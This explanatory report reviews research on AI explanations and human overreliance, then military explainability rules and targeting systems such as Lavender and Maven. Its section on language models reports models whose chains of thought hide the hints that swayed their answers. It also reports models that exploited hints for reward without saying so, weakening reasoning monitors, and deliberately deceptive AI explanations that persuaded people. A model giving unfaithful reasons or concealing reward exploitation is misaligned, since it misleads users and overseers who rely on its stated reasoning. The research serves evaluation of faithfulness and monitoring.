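Here *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* is the benefit of correcting a mistake and *c* is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and correcting a mistake is worth 10 points, people should be willing to put up to 2 points' worth of effort into checking. If it is wrong one time in 100, the limit is 0.1 points. An explanation helps by lowering *c*.

To vary the effort, the researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended the correct exit 80 per cent of the time, and unaided people in a pilot study scored 83.5 per cent. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted a path to its chosen exit. When that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the mistake. Five studies with 731 people tested different parts of the theory.

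The first study compared mazes measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong advice on the medium mazes than on the smallest ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where searching for the exit was hardest. It made no notable difference on the two smaller sizes, although the team had predicted it would help on the medium mazes.

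Other studies in the series varied how hard the explanation was to check. A long list of directions such as "left, up, right" contains the same information as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace it through the maze. Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to check. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers, as expected if people weigh effort against reward.

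These results are good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable. People refused more bad advice without being forced to think first, as long as checking was much easier than doing the task. However, every mistake in the maze left a visible sign, while the explanations in the LSAT experiment gave none because someone had written a sensible argument for each wrong answer. If a classifier mistakes a pipe for a launch tube and highlights it, the highlight may not reveal the mistake either.

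The theory also implies that as AI makes fewer mistakes, checking any one answer becomes less worthwhile. The experiments did not test this directly, since the AI's accuracy was about 80 per cent throughout.

### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations improve decisions on individual cases only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A person may have to search many of the 2,500 squares in a 50-by-50 maze to find the way out, but checking a highlighted route means following only the squares on it.

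Whether an explanation lets a user verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that confirms it, the user can accept the answer. If an AI labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

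Like the highlighted review, most explanations of classifiers show what influenced the model and leave the user to work out whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this often fails. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the user may then reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

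An analyst could verify only some of an AI's answers. If the software identifies a vehicle as a rocket launcher and retrieves the previous day's picture of the same vehicle with its launcher raised, the analyst can check the match. If the software predicts that the crew will attack tomorrow, no explanation can help the analyst verify that today. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will commit another crime, because the outcome partly depends on events that neither the AI nor the person using it can see.

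Fok and Weld's argument makes faithfulness less important than much of the field has assumed. Suppose an AI picks the correct exit from a maze because of an accidental pattern in its training data, and separate software then draws a valid path to that exit. The path proves the answer right even though the AI didn't use it, and that is enough for a single decision. Faithfulness matters much more to an operator deciding whether to delegate future missions, who needs to know how the AI will behave when nobody can check each answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to advice on individual cases and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's abilities over time.

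### How well the verification argument holds up

Fok and Weld support their claim with a list of 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation allow people to verify the answer? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | None |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people did as well with advice and confidence alone |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The five successes were the maze experiments, two on answering factual questions, and two in which people could interact with the explanations. The three results in the middle row include Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT experiments.

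The match may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments' results were public, and an explanation that has helped people is easier to describe as verifiable. A stronger test would have independent judges classify the explanations without knowing the results. The list also gives all results equal weight, although one comes from an experiment in which nine people saw explanations and others come from experiments with hundreds. Several of the experiments used the same few tasks, such as predicting income or reoffending.

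Some evidence does not fit perfectly. The highlighted words in book reviews did not let people verify the AI's label, but they still helped people when the AI was wrong. On the medium mazes, the highlighted path let people verify the AI's answer but did not reduce overreliance. Verification therefore seems to help only if it saves enough effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted. Fok and Weld themselves describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

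The Army's two-plan experiment is harder to classify. The agent's reasons helped students notice what its plan had left out, but did not prove that the plan was right. This counts as verification if verification includes checking an argument for gaps. That broader definition makes the theory harder to disprove, but it is probably more useful to the armed forces, since few military decisions can be proved right as easily as a path through a maze.

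Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of counting overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts a wrong answer from the AI, most studies would count this as overreliance, although accepting it was clearly the better choice. Fok and Weld propose judging whether people relied on whichever was more likely to be right, given what they could know at the time. This is a fairer way to judge an individual analyst. The usual count is still useful in a controlled experiment, because both groups receive the same wrong advice and any difference between them comes from the explanations or from chance.

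### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a different kind of assistance, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several possible answers and lets the person decide, without recommending one. Fok and Weld, who call this evaluative explainable AI, think it may keep people from fixing on one answer too early. Intelligence analysts ought to work in a similar way. For an unidentified vehicle, the software might list the evidence for a rocket launcher, the evidence for a lorry carrying pipes, and the evidence that fits neither.

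Some conditions in the review experiment come close to this design. When the software highlighted evidence for both labels, a reader could see both the favourable opening of a review and its damning final sentence. In a pilot study on beer reviews, explanations covering both labels increased reliance on wrong advice less than explanations of the recommended label alone, but they did slightly worse overall.

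The adaptive version, which displayed the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure, made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, as intended. But it did not significantly improve their final decisions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that some people may have doubted the AI without being able to find the right answer. The AI also made a few mistakes with high confidence, and in those cases the adaptive version displayed no opposing evidence.

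These conditions test only part of Miller's proposal, because people still saw a recommendation before they had formed their own view. Removing the recommendation should make it harder to follow the AI blindly, but people would also lose its correct advice in easy cases and have more to read in every case.

### Why trust can rise when decisions do not improve

Explanations are linked more consistently to trust than to decision quality. Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.2 between explanations and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

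The narrow interval describes only the average across studies. The studies varied far more than chance would explain, and an estimated 78 per cent of the variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between them. The reported spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4, so in some settings explanations may have practically no relationship with trust.

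People can trust a system more without making better decisions. Most people already accept most good advice, so extra trust can increase their acceptance of bad advice more than their acceptance of good advice. This happened in the invented example of the 100 vehicle images, where the score fell because more than half of the extra advice the user accepted was wrong.

In the experiment on meals, people whose ratings showed more trust in the AI were significantly more likely to accept the wrong ingredient when the AI made a mistake, but not significantly more likely to follow its advice when it was right.

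Whether people like an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. In a test using beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher found the AI helpful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' decisions were about equally accurate.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further. People were also more confident when they were more likely to be right, so asking users how sure they are may help identify cases that need a second opinion.

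Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that researchers should stop using trust to judge explanations. They think trust should grow as people use a reliable system, and that designing explanations to increase trust could mislead users about what the system can do. They recommend randomly assigning people to do the same task with or without an explanation and comparing the results. Where possible, they would also measure how well the person and the machine each do the task alone.

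In one encouraging experiment, people identified a tree's species from a picture of a leaf. Davis and colleagues report that people who saw only the machine's answer did about as well as the machine, which suggests that they mostly followed it. People who also saw an explanation did better than both the machine and those who saw only its answer. The experimenters did not test people without AI, because they did not expect untrained participants to be able to do the task.

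### What carries over to military use

None of these experiments tested soldiers, analysts or commanders. The participants were mostly online workers who had never done the task, and they finished in well under an hour. A trained analyst knows more than the AI about some things and could catch mistakes that a novice would miss. But experience can also lead people to take mental shortcuts, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that many diagnostic errors come from bias rather than ignorance.

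The stakes were also tiny. In the review experiment, people earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of up to a dollar for scoring above 90 per cent. The maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when a correct answer is worth more, so analysts might rely less on bad advice than online workers do. But an analyst with hundreds of images to review has less time for each, which makes checking harder. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

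The researchers knew the right answers, and in the review experiment they removed ambiguous examples and told participants immediately whether each decision was correct. Military users often lack these advantages. An analyst may find out weeks later that a vehicle was a lorry, or may never find out. Feedback may have helped the people judging book reviews notice that the AI was unreliable, and people without it have fewer chances to notice.

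The AI also made frequent errors. It was wrong on 16 per cent of the reviews, 20 per cent of the mazes, 25 per cent of the meals and 35 per cent of the LSAT questions. A system that an armed force had accepted for service should be wrong less often, at least in familiar conditions, so users would see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

Some remedies would be easier to adopt than others. Software can display a confidence score without slowing anyone down, although someone has to keep the score accurate. An analyst preparing a report could record a judgement before opening the AI's recommendation. A crew with 20 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft could not wait 30 seconds for advice.

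## Explanations written by language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer a question and give reasons for the answer in the same reply. Earlier methods needed extra software to draw a heat map or fit a surrogate model, and the user then had to interpret the result. A language model gives its reasons in ordinary sentences, and the user can ask follow-up questions. An analyst could ask why a vehicle is probably a rocket launcher and get a paragraph about its tube, its chassis and the unit parked beside it.

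A language model may give its reasons before or after its answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and then answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought.

### Why a convincing reason may not be the real one

A language model writes both its answer and its explanation by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer. MYCIN could print the rules it had used because it kept a record of them. A language model has learned from a vast number of human explanations, so it can give the reasons a person would give for the label "launcher" even if the label depended on the parade ground in the background.

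Training probably encourages convincing explanations, because developers tune models on people's preferences. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The paper uses "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Users often miss this distinction. When 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, nine took at least some of its replies as fairly faithful accounts of how it worked. The three who firmly rejected that idea all knew a lot about language models.

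A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the answer can depend on the text the model has already written. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), citing research by Esakkiraja and colleagues, notes that the answer may also be settled before the reasoning starts. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. If a false step makes no difference, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Lanham and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023 and found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

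### The hint test

Researchers most often test faithfulness by adding something that could influence a model's answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a recent version:

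1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers with an acknowledgement:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

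If a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 21 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 70 per cent. This rate may be too low, because the model might have switched some answers for reasons unrelated to the hint and would then have no influence to acknowledge.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that two reasoning models usually did not acknowledge the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers could not treat length as a sign of candour. Rewarding models for correct answers improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit the hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2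 per cent of the time.

Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
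| Tags in the question marked it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Across these five hints, the models switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time. In roughly one in ten of all hinted trials, they switched and their reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning was least likely to mention appeals to an expert or to consistency. This is worrying for military use because if an analyst mentions the commander's view while asking a question, that view could influence the answer and be missing from the reasons.

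A rough keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A user who sees only the final answer could therefore miss most of the evidence that a hint had influenced it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests on ordinary questions, including pairs that should get opposite answers. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether the eastern road is longer than the valley road, and yes again when asked whether the valley road is longer. If it gives a different argument each time, at least one is probably a justification for saying yes. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

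*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published evidence that year that their newest models' written reasoning was becoming less reliable for monitoring.

### The score depends on the judge

A single faithfulness percentage can be misleading because the figure can vary with the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A keyword search classed 74.4 per cent of them as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised the figure to 82.6 per cent, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classed 69.7 per cent as faithful.

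The two methods disagreed most on the professor hint, where the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and Claude gave 53.9 per cent. They were measuring slightly different things. For example, a model might mention in its chain of thought that the professor favours B, then give a technical argument for B as if the professor's opinion had played no part. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge would probably reject it because the reasoning doesn't present the hint as a cause of the answer.

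The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh when Claude was the judge. It is unclear which method is more accurate, because Young did not compare them with human labels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's, so an agency comparing two products on faithfulness would have to test both with the same hints and the same judge.

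### Can the reasons help predict the model?

An explanation can leave out something that influenced the model's answer and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the reasons a model gives help an observer predict its other answers, much as DARPA's teams tested users' mental models.

In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

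$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models behave.

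But most of that information did not require special access to the model. When the researchers swapped in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the observers kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain, perhaps because different models give similar weight to the same facts. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. A model's own explanations had a small advantage in all five families, so they do seem to contain some extra information.

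Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The gain was lowest on such dilemmas, at 6 per cent on average, compared with 42.8 per cent on predicting diabetes. A medic deciding whether to delegate triage would have reason to test the model's choices directly instead of relying on its stated principles.

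The observers in these tests were language models, which read every explanation in full. People may not.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how people judge a language model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

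The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and measured how often the right one was given the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent, while the estimates of people who read the standard explanations scored 59 to 60 per cent. The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

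In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54 per cent with the long versions and 57 per cent with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the explanations helped more than their length. The researchers selected the cases in which the explanation expressed doubt when the model's confidence was low and certainty when it was high. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at spotting its wrong answers. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of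 the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues measured whether people followed a language model's advice. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The model, a fictional one called Theta, answered half of the questions correctly. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

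| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. People who saw an explanation but no sources still scored less than the 50 per cent they would have got by always agreeing. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is the pattern explainable AI researchers have been looking for.

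Adding an explanation to the sources brought back some of the overreliance, but it also made people accept more right answers, so the best choice depends on the system's accuracy. At these acceptance rates, people would get more answers right with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone if Theta was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, although they would also accept more of its mistakes.

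Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and several wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links could instead lend credibility to a wrong answer. An analyst faces a further problem if several linked reports repeat the same mistaken sighting.

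Explanations sometimes exposed Theta's mistakes. One reply included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so other features of those questions may also have affected the result.

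### Persuasive arguments for false claims

A language model can generate explanations for false answers as readily as for true ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, while another also saw explanations that GPT-3 had written to support them.

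False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither scoring well on a test of reflective thinking nor distrusting AI reliably protected people.

Weak logic made the deceptive explanations less convincing. For a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand, one explanation was that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both statements are true, they do not show that Newsmax planned to expand. A reader can notice such a gap without outside information. A valid argument from a false premise is harder to catch because the reader has to check the premise.

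The researchers removed incoherent explanations beforehand, so the experiment shows the effect of selected deceptive explanations, not how often an ordinary model misleads people. They also mislabelled one of their published examples, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. If the experiment included this item, at least one "deceptive" explanation was persuasive because it was correct.

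As in the earlier controlled tests, the participants in these three studies were members of the public, not trained analysts.

### Reading the model's internal activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of relying on its written reasons. For example, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from answers known to be right or wrong, then use it to estimate from the activations whether a new answer is right. Research cited by Young suggests that activations can contain information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the chain of thought.

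Like network dissection, a probe shows what information is present inside the model, not whether the model used it. A probe that works on exam questions may also fail on intelligence reports, so someone has to test it on suitable cases and decide what score should trigger a warning. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which developers usually do not give to customers who use a commercial model over the internet.

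For these reasons, the immediate users are developers and specialist evaluators. An operator deciding whether to send a drone down a valley can do little with a list of activations, but might use a simple warning that specialists have derived from them. Mayne and colleagues cite several attempts to train models to describe internal information more accurately in words, including work from 2026 on "activation oracles". Such descriptions would be much easier for an operator to use, but researchers would again have to check that they were faithful.

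### Reasons that software can check

Some written reasons can be checked automatically. In Faithful CoT, a method proposed by Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which ordinary software runs to get the answer. To estimate a convoy's fuel needs, the program might multiply the distance by each vehicle's consumption and add a reserve. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because it produced the result, as MYCIN's rules did. It can still be wrong if the model left out a vehicle, but a logistics officer could see the omission. The method does not work for questions that nobody can reduce to a calculation or formal rules, such as what an enemy commander intends.

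Another approach is to ask the model what change to the input would have altered its answer, make that change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that changed the answer as intended. However, Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness in the hint test, so a model that can identify a decisive detail may still leave other influences out of its explanation.

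Software could run this check before an analyst sees the explanation. If a model attributes its label to a report of a launch tube, the software could remove the report and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the analyst would know that the report was not essential to it, but would still not know whether the label is right.

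## Military rules on explainability and software used in targeting

Several armed forces now require people to understand the AI they use, but their rules rarely specify how well. This omission matters most for software that recommends targets, because someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may approve a strike on a civilian.

### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. The one closest to explainability says AI should be "traceable", though it does not use the word "explainable". The principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and requires its methods and data sources to be open to audit.

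The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", as far as is appropriate given the harm an unintended attack could do. Read literally, this requires people to be able to explain the technology but does not require the technology to explain itself. An engineer who can explain a system from its design documents and test results might be enough to meet the requirement.

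The directive separately requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. An interface could meet these requirements without showing why the software labelled a vehicle a rocket launcher.

NATO made "explainability and traceability" one of the six principles in its 2021 AI strategy. AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but the principle does not specify who must understand them. Most of its wording concerns review procedures and verification, and it does not require a reason for each output.

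The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), includes a principle called "understanding". Designers must build in ways for the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. In an earlier policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the ministry said that what people need to know depends on their role, and may include how a system fails and when not to use it. The ministry accepted that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, but still required that the people accountable for a system be able to audit it or its outputs.

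| Text | What people must understand | Who must understand it |
|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | The technology, its development and its operation | "Relevant personnel" |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Technologies and data sources | "Relevant personnel" |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The interface | Trained operators |
| NATO principles, 2021 | AI applications | Not specified |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Systems and their outputs | "Relevant individuals" |

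A system can be traceable and auditable without being explainable. Suppose targeting software labels a vehicle as a launcher. The label is traceable if there is a record of the image, the model version, the training data and the person who approved the label. It is auditable if an inspector can use that record to rerun the model and check how well developers tested it. To explain the label, someone also has to find out which features of the image produced it.

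A recent Pentagon instruction treats traceability as record-keeping. Since 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a model turned out to be faulty, investigators could use these records to find the programs it had helped to write, but not to learn why it had written a particular faulty line.

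### American rules in late 2026

The older US texts appear to be still in force, but the department has changed what it means by "responsible AI", which used to refer to putting the 2020 principles into practice. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy "clarifying" the term. It tells the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy does not mention or withdraw the 2020 principles, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

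The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and sets a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive the directive's explainability clause.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator can do this without knowing why the system behaves as it does. The memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024.

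NSPM-11 also gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest version to January 2023. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline and whether the new version will keep the explainability clause.

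The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's practice in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still describes responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the 2020 principles. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan to implement them were incomplete in April 2026, and that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February.

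GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the review told NPR that they were "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, WSKG, 2026).

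Targeting software may fall outside the strictest of these rules. Directive 3000.09 covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. So a program that analyses intelligence and gives a separate strike team a list of targets could be exempt, even if its errors kill people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

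### What Israeli officers alleged about Lavender

The most detailed public allegations about target-recommendation software concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

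According to the officers, the military approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent to be correct. After that, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes per name.

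The officers said the software sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, because many of these people would also have been men. Reviewers also could not use the 90 per cent figure to identify which names were wrong.

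The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides therefore accept that a system combined intelligence about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it predicted who was a militant and whether analysts did the required checks. The Guardian published the officers' accounts at the same time, but it got them from Abraham, so its report does not independently confirm them. The Guardian later reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning in 2021 to find people who resembled known militants.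 The talk makes the denial about prediction harder to accept, but it does not show how long reviewers spent on each name in 2023. The officer also said that people made the decisions.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work at one stage of the war. It is evidence that some reviews were very short, but it is not an average for the whole military. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether Lavender displayed reasons beside a name. If it did, reviewers could hardly have assessed them in 20 seconds.

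### What is known about Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven, the US military's best-known targeting software, in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. GAO says Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video, and directs analysts to unusual or significant activity in near real time. An analyst can check a label such as "truck" by looking at the picture, but can't confirm that way that someone belongs to an armed group.

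Its main interface, the Maven Smart System, combines these detections with other military data on a map. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson describes a display with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places the military must not strike. The boxes show what the software has identified and where, but not why it chose a label.

An officer told Manson that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Faster approval does not necessarily mean worse decisions, because the software may have saved him time on searching and paperwork, and other people may have examined the targets before they reached him. But the figures measure only his speed, and the proportion of wrong targets he approved matters just as much.

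Manson also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since. But operators need to know about weaknesses like the drop in snow, and a short warning could convey this without explaining each label.

Maven's use has grown quickly. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract with the software company Palantir to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version of the system. A press release published by Soldier Systems (2026) in October 2026 lists the Maven Smart System among the programs supported by the Pentagon's new Super Intelligence Office. None of this shows how accurate Maven's current recommendations are or how long reviewers now spend on them.

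New US targeting doctrine could reduce the reviewer's role. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the document, a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story.

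### What an explanation could do for a reviewer

An explanation could expose weak evidence. For example, the software might recommend a man as a target because his phone once belonged to a militant. A reviewer who sees this reason can look for evidence of who uses the phone now, but she needs access to other intelligence and more than 20 seconds to search it.
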